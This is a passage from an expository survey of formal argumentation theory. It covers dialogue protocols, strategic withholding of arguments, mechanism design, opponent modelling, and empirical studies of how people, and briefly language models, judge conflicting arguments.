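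- If Olga is cautious, her own belief outweighs Paul's bare claim, so she claims *not-safe*. Paul, who is also cautious, asks why. She can only offer *not-safe* as its own support, he can only repeat his challenge, and the dialogue ends without agreement.

In the second case, Paul never gets to mention the airbag, although their combined beliefs support his claim. If he had to state his reasons with the claim, as Parsons and colleagues assume in part of their analysis, even a cautious Olga would concede. So the outcome depends on both her attitude and a seemingly minor detail of the protocol.

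Prakken finds a similar problem when he fits the full argument about the car into this protocol. Only Olga gets to develop her arguments if she is confident, and only Paul does if she is thoughtful. Prakken concludes that it is hard, if not impossible, for agents using this protocol to exchange arguments both for and against the same claim.

### Who can mislead whom

Parsons and colleagues say that one agent convinces another of *p* if it asserts *p* and the other accepts it. The first agent misleads the second if it would not accept *p* itself. For example, a confident but skeptical Paul could use an argument he knows is defeated to assert that his car is safe.

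They call an agent reliable if it would accept everything it can assert. Five of the nine combinations of attitudes are reliable: credulous with any assertion attitude, cautious with careful, and skeptical with thoughtful. The label can be misleading, since a credulous agent qualifies only because it accepts any claim backed by an argument, however bad the argument is and whoever makes it.

More useful guarantees hold when both agents are discriminating:

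- If both are cautious and careful, one convinces the other of *p* only if it believes *p* more strongly than either believes not-*p*.
- If both are skeptical and thoughtful, one convinces the other of *p* only if *p* is acceptable to both after the dialogue.

Parsons and colleagues point out that agents can still lie, or be mistaken because they lack information. The second guarantee also covers only the arguments each agent can build by the end of the dialogue, which may not include every argument the agents' pooled beliefs support.

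### Agreement that the pooled beliefs do not support

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, give a case in which two skeptical, thoughtful agents agree on a claim that their pooled beliefs defeat. With Paul's car filled in, the agents believe the following:

| Paul | Olga |
|---|---|
| The car has an airbag | If the airbag came from the Leeds factory, the car is not safe (strong) |
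| If it has an airbag, it is safe | |
| The airbag came from the Leeds factory (strong) | |

Paul claims that the car is safe. He has an acceptable argument and knows nothing against it. Olga doesn't know where the airbag came from, so she has no objection and accepts the claim. Together they have enough information to reject it, but each holds only half of the objection.

Parsons and McBurney's protocol, mentioned earlier, rules out such agreements. Agreement between honest and careful agents is therefore not enough to show that the pooled beliefs support a claim. One also has to know which protocol they used.

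Suppose Olga later happens to mention the problem with the Leeds factory, as the richer, nested protocols allow. Paul now has the whole objection and stops believing that his car is safe. Olga still believes it is safe, because she does not know where the airbag came from. If she had doubted it at the start, they would have swapped sides, though the transcript would still record that Paul convinced her. Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge prove that nested protocols allow such swaps.

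The order of arguments can matter too. In another example from the paper on outcomes, again with the car details added, all beliefs are equally strong. Paul believes that this year's model has both an airbag and a roll cage, and that either makes a car safe. Olga believes that the car has an airbag and that no car has both. If Paul argues from the airbag, she accepts that the car is safe. If he argues from the roll cage first, she can object that a car with an airbag cannot have one. His airbag argument then fails too, because she can use what he said about the roll cage against it.

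### When the outcome should be fixed

A protocol has a fixed outcome (outcome determinism) if the rules and the agents' starting information determine the dialogue's outcome. The agents may still have a choice of moves, as long as their choices don't change the outcome.

Parsons and colleagues describe two views on whether the order of moves should affect the result of a dialogue. On the tactical view it should, because agents should be able to influence the result through skill. On the other view, a dialogue should work like a well-designed auction, where the result depends on how much the bidders value the goods and not on the order of their bids.

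They propose as a test that the outcome is independent of the order of assertions if and only if the agents accept exactly those propositions that are acceptable given their pooled beliefs. The "if" half is sound, because the pooled beliefs do not depend on what anyone says. The "only if" half is doubtful, because its proof assumes that whenever the agents accept something their pooled beliefs defeat, a different dialogue could have brought out the objection. A protocol might not allow that dialogue. For instance, a protocol that ended every dialogue before anyone could accept anything would have a fixed outcome, whatever the pooled beliefs supported.

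There is a good case for a fixed outcome in medicine. If two hospital agents are deciding whether a patient should have a drug, the answer should not depend on which of them speaks first. It should also be the answer their combined information supports, since a protocol that always rejected the drug would also have a fixed outcome.

A fixed outcome would defeat the purpose of a debating contest, because if the information given to each side already determined the winner, the contest would show who had the better information, not who argued better. A trial falls somewhere in between, because the parties compete, but most people would not want the verdict to depend on which side has the better lawyer. Parsons and colleagues leave the question of which settings need which kind of protocol to further work.

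Fixing the outcome also takes a lot of communication. The agents could assert everything they believe, but this has the same drawbacks as pooling their belief bases instead of holding an inquiry. Ideally, they would state only what is relevant to the topic, but Parsons and colleagues see no systematic way to identify this in advance, because a statement may turn out to be relevant at any time. The best method they offer is for agents to answer each challenge with every argument they have, assert every rule that might supply the next step, and speak without taking turns.

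### How hard the reasoning is

The bounds on termination count moves but ignore the work of choosing them. To follow its attitude, an agent has to find out which arguments it can build, and Parsons and colleagues show that this is very hard in ordinary propositional logic:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Do the agent's beliefs, taken together, entail *p*? | co-NP-complete |
| Does some consistent set of them entail *p*? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
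| Is a given proof free of unnecessary premises? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does any argument contradict a premise of a given argument? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given argument free of such attackers? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

All known methods for co-NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. The Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ problems are thought to be harder still, meaning that they would remain difficult even with instant answers to every NP-complete problem.

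The difficulty is clear in the second question, where the agent has to find a set of beliefs such that *p* is true in every case where those beliefs are all true. With 30 beliefs there are more than a billion possible sets, and checking a single set may mean going through an enormous number of cases.

Confident, careful, credulous and cautious agents need only find and compare arguments for and against *p*. Thoughtful and skeptical agents must also look for attackers of those arguments, then for attackers of those attackers, so the attitudes with the most attractive guarantees require the most computation.

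These are worst-case results, and an agent with a few simple rules may never reach the worst case. A designer can also choose a simpler logic. If the logic allows only facts and rules such as "if *a* and *b*, then *c*", an agent can check a proof in polynomial time, but agents can no longer express some statements, such as "*a* or *b*".

### Rules that nobody can check

An attitude depends on what an agent privately believes. If Paul says that his car is safe, Olga can't tell whether he has an acceptable argument for it, a defeated one, or none. Prakken calls a protocol's semantics public if the legal moves never depend on the agents' belief bases. A protocol that requires attitudes therefore does not have public semantics, and it also fails McBurney and Parsons's externalization test. They cite a protocol by Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons as one that fails.

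McBurney and Parsons object that an agent can fake the required mental state, the same objection made to the sincerity condition in FIPA ACL. They also object in principle to imposing a code of correct thought, citing the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's view that science has progressed despite such codes. The second objection is weaker, at least for software, because a hospital might reasonably insist that its agents check for counterarguments before recommending a drug, even if such codes don't help science.

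One reply is that attitudes belong to an agent's strategy, not to the protocol. The protocol would then require only that moves fit together, which anyone with a transcript can check, and a separate analysis would show what happens when agents with particular attitudes use it. Prakken describes this as one of two approaches in the field, the other being to have the protocol enforce rationality as well.

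Moving attitudes into the strategy makes the protocol easier to enforce, but the guarantees about who can convince whom still hold only if the agents actually have those attitudes. Even the termination proof depends on this, because it assumes that Paul takes his premises from a finite belief base. If he makes them up, he can answer every *why* with a new reason, and the dialogue can again go on forever.

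If one organisation builds all the agents, it can inspect their programs to make sure they follow the right strategy. In an open system, a designer needs rules that do not depend on what the agents believe, such as a limit on the number of turns. This limit guarantees that the dialogue ends even when agents lie, but it may cut off a good argument. Agents may also break public rules. *Aspects of Protocol Conformance in Inter-agent Dialogue* (2003) warns against assuming that agents in a negotiation will follow the protocol, and describes a way to enforce some protocols during a dialogue. Such enforcement can block an illegal move, but it cannot check whether an agent believes the premises of a legal one.

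## How agents choose moves and when withholding an argument pays

No public rule can force an agent to reveal an argument, because nobody else can tell that the agent has it. A protocol also usually lets an agent choose among several arguments it is willing to use, and an agent that chooses badly can lose a dialogue it could have won.

### Winning strategies

A standard game for grounded semantics shows the difference a choice can make. The proponent states an argument, and the players then take turns attacking whatever the other has just said. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and a player who cannot move loses. Paul opens by arguing that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga's only attack is the newspaper reports about airbags. Paul has two possible replies:

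- Newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga has no answer to this.
- The reports were about a different model. Olga can answer with a recall notice that lists Paul's model, and Paul has no answer to that.

Paul loses if he picks the second reply, but he has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the other player does. In this game, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the opening argument belongs to the grounded extension, as Paul's does. If he loses, he has chosen badly, and his argument still belongs to the extension. A single win is equally weak evidence, because the opponent may have missed a better attack. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* presents a game in which one win for the proponent is enough to show that the argument belongs to the grounded extension.

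Results like these normally assume that both players can see every argument and every attack. *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, by Grossi and van der Hoek, studies how far winning still matches the grounded extension when players are unsure which arguments attack which. In most disputes, players also have arguments the others have never heard.

### Hiding one argument to save another

Suppose the garage that inspected Paul's car joins the discussion. The three of them have four arguments:

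| Argument | Held by | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Paul | The car passed its inspection last month, so it is safe | nothing |
| b | Olga | A mechanic says the garage passes cars without checking them, so the inspection proves nothing | a1 |
| c | The garage | The mechanic made this up after the garage fired him, so nobody should believe it | b |
| a2 | Paul | The mechanic emailed Paul the same complaint before he lost his job, so he did not make it up afterwards | c |

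Paul cares only about a1. If the agents reveal all their arguments, a2 is the only unattacked one, so *F*(∅) = {a2}. a2 defends b by attacking c, so the grounded extension is {a2, b}. Paul's claim fails and Olga wins.

If Paul says nothing about the email, nothing attacks c. Argument c then defends a1 against b, and the grounded extension becomes {c, a1}. Paul wins with a claim that would be defeated if all three parties pooled their arguments. Black and Hunter's inquiry strategy would have required him to mention the email, but an agent trying to sell something has no reason to follow it.

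### When revealing everything is the best policy

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, ask when an agent gains nothing by withholding arguments. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory concerned with finding rules under which self-interested players produce the result the designer wants. In their mechanism, all agents submit sets of arguments at the same time, and the mechanism accepts the grounded extension of everything submitted. Agents cannot invent arguments, because an outside verifier would catch and exclude them. But they can withhold arguments, which Rahwan and Larson consider almost impossible to detect.

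Agent *i* gains *uᵢ*(*s*, *t*) by playing *s* when the others play *t*. A strategy *s*\* is dominant if *uᵢ*(*s*\*, *t*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*s*, *t*) for every alternative *s* and every *t*. The mechanism is strategy-proof if revealing everything is a dominant strategy for every agent.

People in a conversation take turns rather than submit everything at once, but taking turns would not stop Paul from hiding the email. A designer who wants the outcome to match the pooled arguments needs a1 to fail if Paul has the email and succeed if he does not. Under any protocol, Paul can have the email and act exactly as he would if he had never seen it. Game theorists call the general form of this point the revelation principle, and it is why Rahwan and Larson study only the simultaneous case.

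They assume that each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, like a politician who loses face whenever an argument fails. They prove that the mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent has an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of its own. An argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. For example, a2 indirectly defeats a1 because the path from a2 through c and b to a1 has three attacks.

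Rahwan and Larson also state the converse, that the mechanism is never strategy-proof when some agent's arguments defeat one another in this way. Their proof is a single example, in which the agent has a further argument that b also attacks, so hiding a2 raises its total from one accepted argument to two. The car dispute is a counterexample to the general claim. Paul gets one argument accepted whether he reveals the email (a2 is accepted) or hides it (a1 is accepted), and he never gets more by hiding it, whatever the others submit.

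An agent may care much more about having one argument accepted than another. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé therefore assume that each agent cares only about getting one focal argument accepted. The mechanism is then strategy-proof if and only if, whatever the other agents submit, hiding arguments never gets an agent's focal argument accepted when revealing everything would not. This condition nearly restates the definition of strategy-proofness, and they concede that it is difficult to apply.

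Revealing everything is an agent's best policy if none of its own arguments directly or indirectly defeats its focal argument, a condition that one can check on the graph. The proof relies on the fact that adding an argument to a framework can remove another from the grounded extension only by directly or indirectly defeating it. An agent that meets the condition can therefore add its arguments one at a time without removing its focal argument from the grounded extension.

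The condition is demanding because the path can run through other people's arguments. The email alone does not contradict the claim that the car passed its inspection, and the conflict appears only once Olga has brought up the mechanic and the garage has replied. Paul does not need to know which arguments the others actually have, but he does need to know that no arguments they might have could complete such a path, which is hard to know in an open dispute. The guarantee is lost if even one agent fails the condition.

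It also excludes some harmless cases. If Paul has a video of the garage inspecting his car carefully, he can use it to attack b directly. Revealing the email is then harmless because a1 survives either way, even though the path from a2 to a1 remains.

If agents can also lie, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé further require that no argument outside an agent's own set directly or indirectly defends its focal argument. Paul fails this condition too, because c defends a1. If the garage stayed silent, he could make up the story about the mechanic's grudge himself. A designer would do better to find a way to verify arguments than to hope that the condition holds.

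Changing the semantics does not remove the problem. Pan, Larson and Rahwan found in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that, in general, no strategy-proof mechanism can choose among preferred extensions without bias.

### How hard it is to find a good move

Speaking can also hurt an agent by giving its opponent information to use against it. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) takes an example from earlier work by Satoh and Takahashi. A murder suspect is confronted with an ID card found near the scene and says that somebody had stolen it. When accused of being the only person nearby, the suspect claims to have been at facility A at the time. Nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so the alibi lets the prosecutor attack the story about the theft, which was not possible before.

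In the game that Governatori and colleagues study, the players share all the facts and some of the rules for drawing conclusions, and each also has private rules. A move is a set of private rules that, together with the shared ones, proves the player's claim. Those rules then become shared, and the other player must prove the opposite or lose. The logic is sceptical, so if two rules support opposite conclusions and neither rule has priority, neither conclusion follows.

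Two of their examples show that neither saying as little as possible nor saying everything is a safe policy. The first fits Paul's car. He can argue that it is safe because it passed its inspection. He can also argue that the company that used to own it serviced its cars every month, and that a car serviced every month is safe. Olga has a rule that cars serviced every month have had heavy use, and another that an old car with heavy use is not safe. If Paul mentions only the inspection, she cannot show heavy use, and he wins. If he mentions the servicing, he supplies the premise she was missing, and she can block his conclusion. In the second example, a player who gives only one reason loses, and can win only by adding a second rule that undermines a premise the opponent's reply needs.

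Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether any set of private rules achieves a player's aim at a given turn is NP-complete. In the logic they use, working out what a given set of rules proves takes only linear time. The difficulty comes from choosing the set, since the number of possible sets doubles with each extra rule. The result covers only the current turn. Rules that prove Paul's claim now may help Olga on her next move, so planning the whole dialogue requires looking further ahead.

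Governatori, Maher and Olivieri compare such games to legal argument and describe them as less about finding a joint truth than about one player imposing a view on the other.

### Planning against a particular opponent

Paul could decide whether to mention the servicing if he knew how Olga would respond. An opponent model is an agent's estimate of what the other side knows and how it is likely to argue.

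Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, compare three such models. In the simplest, Paul has a view about which arguments Olga knows, which ones she thinks he knows, and so on. The second adds probabilities. The third also includes arguments that Paul cannot identify but suspects she has, so he can allow for a surprise. In their tests, agents performed better with the richer models. All three models assume that the opponent plays as well as it can, given what it knows.

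*Optimization of Probabilistic Argumentation With Markov Decision Models* (Hadoux, Beynier and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the agent knows how likely each of its opponent's replies is, perhaps from earlier dialogues with similar opponents, but not which arguments the opponent starts with. It treats the dialogue as a planning problem in which the agent can see its own arguments and everything said so far, but not the opponent's private arguments. The model rewards the agent for reaching its goal and penalises each step, so it favours short dialogues.

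One example is a debate about whether e-sport is a sport. The opponent can object that it is not physical (80% likely as an opening reply) or that the International Olympic Committee does not list it (20%). The agent could answer the first objection by saying that e-sport takes concentration and makes people tired, or that not all sports are physical. The computed plan always uses the second answer, because the opponent could reply to the first that work is also tiring but is not a sport. If the opponent brings up the Olympic Committee, the plan is to point out that chess is a sport.

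This debate has only eight arguments, but a straightforward version of the planning problem has more than four billion states. Hadoux and colleagues therefore simplify it before solving it, for instance by removing irrelevant arguments and any argument that faces an unanswerable attack. The e-sport plan then takes 0.56 seconds to compute, compared with more than half an hour without the simplifications. They also timed artificial debates of increasing size:

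| Arguments in the debate | Without simplification | With every simplification |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,313 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 7 | over 30 minutes | 6.7 seconds |
| 8 | over 30 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 9 | over 30 minutes | over 30 minutes |

Hadoux and colleagues thought the method was very unlikely to handle more than about a dozen arguments. *An Automated Planning Approach for Generating Argument Dialogue Strategies* (2016) put the limit of existing methods at ten arguments. It proposed treating persuasion as a classical planning problem, assigning probabilities to what the opponent believes but assuming nothing about how the opponent chooses its moves.

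The times measure only how quickly an agent can compute a plan, not how often the plan would persuade anyone. The quality of a plan also depends on how accurate its probabilities are. One of the simplifications is to assume that an opponent will always find an unanswerable attack if there is one, so the agent would never make the point about concentration, even to someone who would not think of the reply.

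Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues (2013), in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, have an agent use its past dialogues to estimate how likely an opponent is to know further arguments, given the ones already in the opponent model. Calculating these likelihoods exactly takes exponential time, so they estimate them by random sampling. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and options for updating an opponent model in persuasion dialogues*, argued that researchers had given few clear formal reasons why an opponent model should help, and looked for conditions under which it does.

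*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) presents a system that models what a listener believes and cares about. It searches for good moves by sampling possible continuations of the dialogue, which is fast enough for a live conversation. With human participants, the system was more persuasive than a baseline that ignored their beliefs and concerns, because it chose arguments to suit the listener. An agent that knows Olga this well also knows which objections she is unlikely to think of, so it can win with an argument that a better-informed buyer would defeat.

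## Whether people judge arguments as the formal semantics predict

An agent that chooses its arguments by computing an extension will persuade people only if they weigh arguments in roughly the same way. Olga doesn't know Dung's theory, and she need not accept an argument just because another argument has defeated its attacker. Evidence about human judgement might also help a designer choose between grounded and preferred semantics, since the formal theory doesn't settle that choice.

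Researchers have mostly defended a semantics with examples and their own intuitions. Rahwan and colleagues decided to test such intuitions experimentally. They quote the philosopher John Horty, who had "not done a formal survey" but found that most people he asked were suspicious of conclusions reached by floating reinstatement.

### Partial recovery

Rahwan and colleagues approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai and showed them arguments in the simple pattern, like those about Mary's phone bill. Participants rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average was 5.9 when they saw only A, 4.0 when they also saw its attacker B, and 5.2 when they saw C as well. C restored much but not all of their confidence in A. Dung's theory cannot express this difference, because A belongs to the extension both when nothing attacks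 it and when C defends it.

In a second study, 47 people saw either the simple pattern or the floating one, as in the example of Cody. Confidence in A recovered about equally in both groups, though grounded semantics predicts no recovery in the floating pattern. Rahwan and colleagues took this as evidence for preferred semantics. They also found no sign that the recovery depended on whether participants preferred C to D, which fits the sceptical version of preferred semantics.

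The recovery may be incomplete simply because C weakened people's belief in B's conclusion without convincing them it was false. In a separate check with 18 people, C lowered confidence in that conclusion only from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means "as false as true". Someone who still thinks Mary may well limit her phone usage has a good reason to be less sure about her bill.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest a different cause. People can think of objections to almost any argument but set them aside for the sake of an experiment. Once the experimenter raises an objection, participants' own doubts start to affect their ratings too.

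Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen tested this idea in three online experiments, reported in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. They recruited 130 people for each experiment and analysed the 103, 96 and 110 complete sets of responses.

| What participants saw | Average rating of A's conclusion |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 5.61 before B, 5.21 after C |
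| All three arguments at once | 5.12 |
| The general rules behind the arguments, then A, B and C in turn | Higher than in the first experiment both before B and after C, with a similar drop |

The first experiment replicated the partial recovery. People who saw everything at once did not give higher ratings, although they should have if the drop came from being surprised by an objection. People who were told in advance how A might fail had higher initial confidence, and the drop remained. Prakken and a colleague had also suggested that one objection makes others seem more likely, but on that view the warning should have lowered initial confidence and reduced the drop.

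These results weaken the explanation but don't rule it out. People who see all three arguments together still read an objection, which may remind them of other objections. More people also abandoned the second experiment than either of the other two, so it may have been harder. People who find a task hard may choose ratings near the middle.

The cause matters because some researchers have cited the original study in support of gradual semantics, which give each argument a degree of acceptability. Many of these semantics rank any unattacked argument above any attacked one, even if other arguments have defeated the attacker. But both studies only compared A before and after an attack, so they don't show that people prefer a weak argument nobody has attacked to a strong one that has survived an attack.

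### Which way an attack runs

Participants may also have had a different set of attacks in mind. In the phone example, B's premise is that Mary has a speech disorder, and C's conclusion is that she does not. Rahwan and colleagues treated C as attacking B, but a reader could just as well take B's premise as a reason to doubt C.

Cramer and Guillaume, in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2018), tested whether people judge arguments as the formal semantics predict, in pilot studies with 27 students and 14 experts in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the experts saw the attacks between arguments as one-way. Most participants thought the attacks ran in both directions.

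If B and C attack each other, {B} is a preferred extension as well as {A, C}, and a sceptical reasoner suspends judgement on A. We would then expect a partial recovery from a group in which some people read the attack as mutual and others do not. For the floating results, if B also attacks C and D, {B} is again a preferred extension, so a sceptical reasoner does not accept A under either semantics. The recovery would then no longer favour preferred semantics over grounded.

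For their main study, Cramer and Guillaume used arguments whose direction most people in the pilots had agreed on. One set, in the floating pattern, concerns a specimen of amylase:

- A: A 1972 encyclopaedia lists amylase as an enzyme, so the specimen is an enzyme.
- B: A 2006 article found that amylase is not an enzyme.
- C: A 2011 Harvard study corrects mistakes in that article and concludes that amylase is an active enzyme.
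- D: A 2011 Oxford study also corrects those mistakes, but concludes that amylase is an inactive enzyme.

### CF2 semantics

Cramer and Guillaume compared grounded and preferred semantics with a third, called CF2. The other two accept an argument only as part of a set that defends it. CF2 drops this requirement and instead follows the direction of the attacks:

1. Divide the arguments into groups, putting two arguments in the same group if one can get from each to the other along the arrows.
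2. Take a group that nothing outside it attacks. Choose arguments from it that do not attack each other, and keep adding more until any addition would create a conflict.
3. Set that group aside, and delete every other argument that a chosen argument attacks.
4. Regroup what remains and repeat until nothing is left.

Different choices in step 2 give different extensions. For example, suppose three former colleagues of the mechanic say that he lied about the garage that inspected Paul's car. The first also calls the second a liar, the second calls the third a liar, and the third calls the first a liar. Their statements attack each other in a circle, and each attacks the mechanic's claim, which attacks Paul's argument from the inspection.

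Grounded and preferred semantics accept nothing here, because defending the first colleague against the third would require accepting the second, whom the first calls a liar. Under CF2, we can believe any one of the three. Whichever we choose, we reject the mechanic's claim and accept the inspection, so Paul's argument is in every extension. This seems sensible if at least one colleague is honest, but no CF2 extension represents the case where all three are lying.

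### Students judge three patterns

The main study tested 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. 45 students saw the simple pattern, 60 saw the floating one, and 25 saw a pattern with a three-way circle like the colleagues'. Each student marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed it in a group of three to five, and then answered again alone. The researchers took a semantics to predict that students would accept an argument if it is in every extension, reject it if every extension attacks it, and mark it undecided otherwise.

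In the simple pattern, most students accepted A and C and rejected B, as all three semantics predict. The exception was a set of news reports in which A claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Only 40% accepted A, probably because the others found the story implausible.

The semantics disagree about A and B in the other two patterns. The table shows how many of the final answers about those arguments each one predicted:

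| Pattern and topic | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating, science | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Floating, calculation tool | 2.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Floating, news | 27.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Three-way circle, science | 12% | 12% | 56% |

Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, analysed the same students' answers in more detail. Across all the arguments, grounded semantics predicted 49.2% of final answers, preferred semantics 68.0% and CF2 semantics 72.4%.

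The floating results are strong evidence that these students did not reason as grounded semantics prescribes. The evidence for CF2 over preferred semantics is weak, because it comes from two arguments judged by 25 students in five groups. Before the discussion, CF2 matched 20 of their 50 answers, preferred semantics matched 11 and neither matched 19. Afterwards the counts were 28, 6 and 16.

Discussion may have improved the students' reasoning, but Guillaume and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have followed their group. The fifty answers came from only five discussions, so they provide much less evidence than fifty independent answers would. The researchers had also told the students that each set had one correct answer, which may have made them more reluctant to stay undecided.

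The students also drew the attacks as arrows. They found 64% of the intended attacks working alone and 80% after discussion. CF2 predicted their final judgements better from the researchers' diagram (72.4%) than from the diagram each student had drawn (63.6%), so the students apparently did not base their judgements on their own drawings.

### Why grounded semantics later did well

Grounded semantics predicted people's judgements much better in the next study, Cramer and Guillaume's *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019). In it, 61 students judged 60 arguments in 12 frameworks, most of them more complex than before. To stop general knowledge from influencing the answers, all the arguments concerned an imaginary island whose inhabitants say where treasure is buried and which of their neighbours not to trust. Students also saw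 a diagram of the attacks between arguments.

CF2 semantics predicted 75.5% of the answers, grounded semantics 75.0% and preferred semantics 68.4%. Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so students who answered "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt matched it almost perfectly. Cramer and Guillaume think the harder task led more students to take this shortcut, but they have not tested this.

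To study the students who departed from grounded semantics, the researchers first excluded 12 whose answers were often incoherent, for instance because they accepted both an argument and its attacker. Of the remaining 49, 27 gave at least one coherent answer that grounded semantics did not predict. CF2 semantics predicted 79.8% of these 27 students' answers, compared with 73.7% for preferred semantics and 73.1% for grounded semantics. The comparison with grounded semantics is partly circular, since the researchers selected these students for departing from it. CF2's lead over preferred semantics is better evidence because it also appears among all 61 students.

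CF2 predicted the students' judgements poorly on one framework, which contains six arguments in a ring, each attacking the next. Preferred semantics allows two selections from the ring, each consisting of every other argument. CF2 also allows selecting just two opposite arguments, because adding any third would create a conflict. On the arguments where this makes a difference, 33% of the 27 students' judgements agreed with CF2, while 60% agreed with preferred semantics.

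*An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2023) proposes SCF2, a variant of CF2 that excludes such pairs. Cramer and van der Torre also designed SCF2 to satisfy principles they consider rational. One is that deleting an argument attacked by every extension should not change the extensions. SCF2 fits the 2019 data slightly, but not significantly, better than CF2. Because those data also helped to motivate SCF2, it needs to be tested on new data.

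### The effect of diagrams

Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, looked at whether people follow the principles behind gradual semantics. They asked 98 master's students in Belgrade to rate the strength of arguments in 16 short disputes. All of them read the arguments, and 57 also saw a diagram. The table gives the average share of tasks in which students complied with each principle:

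| Principle | Text only | With diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Adding unrelated arguments does not change a ranking | 73% | 89% |
| Disputes with the same pattern of attacks get the same ranking | 25% | 64% |
| An unattacked argument is stronger than any attacked one | 47% | 73% |
| An unattacked argument gets the highest rating | 39% | 57% |

Among students who saw diagrams, those who followed one principle tended to follow the others. This general tendency had a modest correlation (0.34) with scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. It had no notable correlation with how much the students trusted their intuition.

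Diagrams may help people keep track of a dispute. They may also lead people to think that the researchers want them to consider the arrows. People in ordinary conversation have no diagram, and without one these students rated unattacked arguments above attacked ones less than half the time.

### Values and unspoken arguments

Polberg and Hunter's *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) used longer and more complex dialogues than Rahwan and colleagues did, and found that personal knowledge missing from the diagram also affected people's judgements. It warns against treating the earlier results as general support for using these semantics in persuasion.

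*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength* shows how much an unspoken argument can matter. Argentine students read about Martina, a diabetic who has lost her insulin and can only save herself by taking some from the house of an acquaintance, Carla. They considered four arguments:

- A: She may take it, because her life depends on it.
- B: She may not, because it is Carla's property.
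- C: She may if she replaces it afterwards.
- D: She may, and need not replace it, because she could take it to save her life even if she were too poor to pay.

In the diagram the researchers used, D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks D, so every semantics discussed here accepts it. Yet only 1% of the 64 students in the first experiment and 4% of the 62 in the second accepted D. When the researchers asked the second group for missing arguments, 19 students responded, and 11 of them objected to D or argued that Martina must replace the insulin. One pointed out that Carla's life would also be in danger if she ran out of insulin.

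The paper concludes that people accept arguments according to the values they hold, more or less regardless of attacks. Its first two experiments give this only mixed support. In the first, a model based on values alone predicted 71.9% of judgements, compared with 69.6% for a model that combined values with attacks and 66.4% for one based on attacks alone. In the second, which measured values differently, the values model predicted 62.9%, the combined model 69.4% and the attacks model 68.5%.

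### Language models as judges

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) compares language models, rather than people, with an argumentation semantics. Four models read debates, including arguments from *Twelve Angry Men*, and ranked the arguments by strength without being shown which arguments attacked or supported which. The study compared their rankings with those of a gradual semantics, which gives every argument a starting score of 0.5, then raises it for supporters and lowers it for attackers. Stronger supporters and attackers change the score more.

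On a set of short debates, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.11 with a simple prompt, where 1 means an identical order. It rose to 0.46 when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. Correlations were generally lower in the longer acts of *Twelve Angry Men*. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are far weaker than current ones, so these results are weak evidence of what models can do now.

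A low correlation is also not necessarily a failure. The semantics gives every argument the same initial weight, so a model that scores an argument lower because it is false will depart from the benchmark. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) instead tested open-weight models against human comparisons of argument quality and found only moderate agreement.

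### Whether the way people argue should matter

Even if a better experiment showed conclusively that people reason according to CF2, it would not follow that they should. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities, yet nobody revises probability theory to match their mistakes. On their view, Dung's semantics describe which arguments hold up logically, not which ones persuade people.

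The comparison with probability is not quite fair, however, because probability theory has support that does not depend on anyone's intuitions about cases. For example, someone whose degrees of belief break its rules can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Researchers have often chosen between grounded and preferred semantics by asking what seems right in an example. The considered judgements of 60 students about Cody should therefore count as evidence if one logician's intuition does.

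Even a unanimous survey could not show that accepting A is right in every floating pattern. In the amylase example, two laboratories independently found mistakes in the article that B relies on, so it is reasonable to reject B even though the laboratories disagree about whether the enzyme is active. If two witnesses contradict each other about everything except that the mechanic lied, their disagreement may be a reason to believe neither. The two cases have the same diagram but differ in how likely it is that both attackers are wrong, which abstract frameworks leave out.

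Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues accept a more limited role for experiments. They say a standard of reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people, or people will find it hard to follow. If people naturally think of arguments as more or less acceptable, that is a reason to develop a theory of degrees of acceptability, but the way the theory assigns those degrees still needs a philosophical defence.

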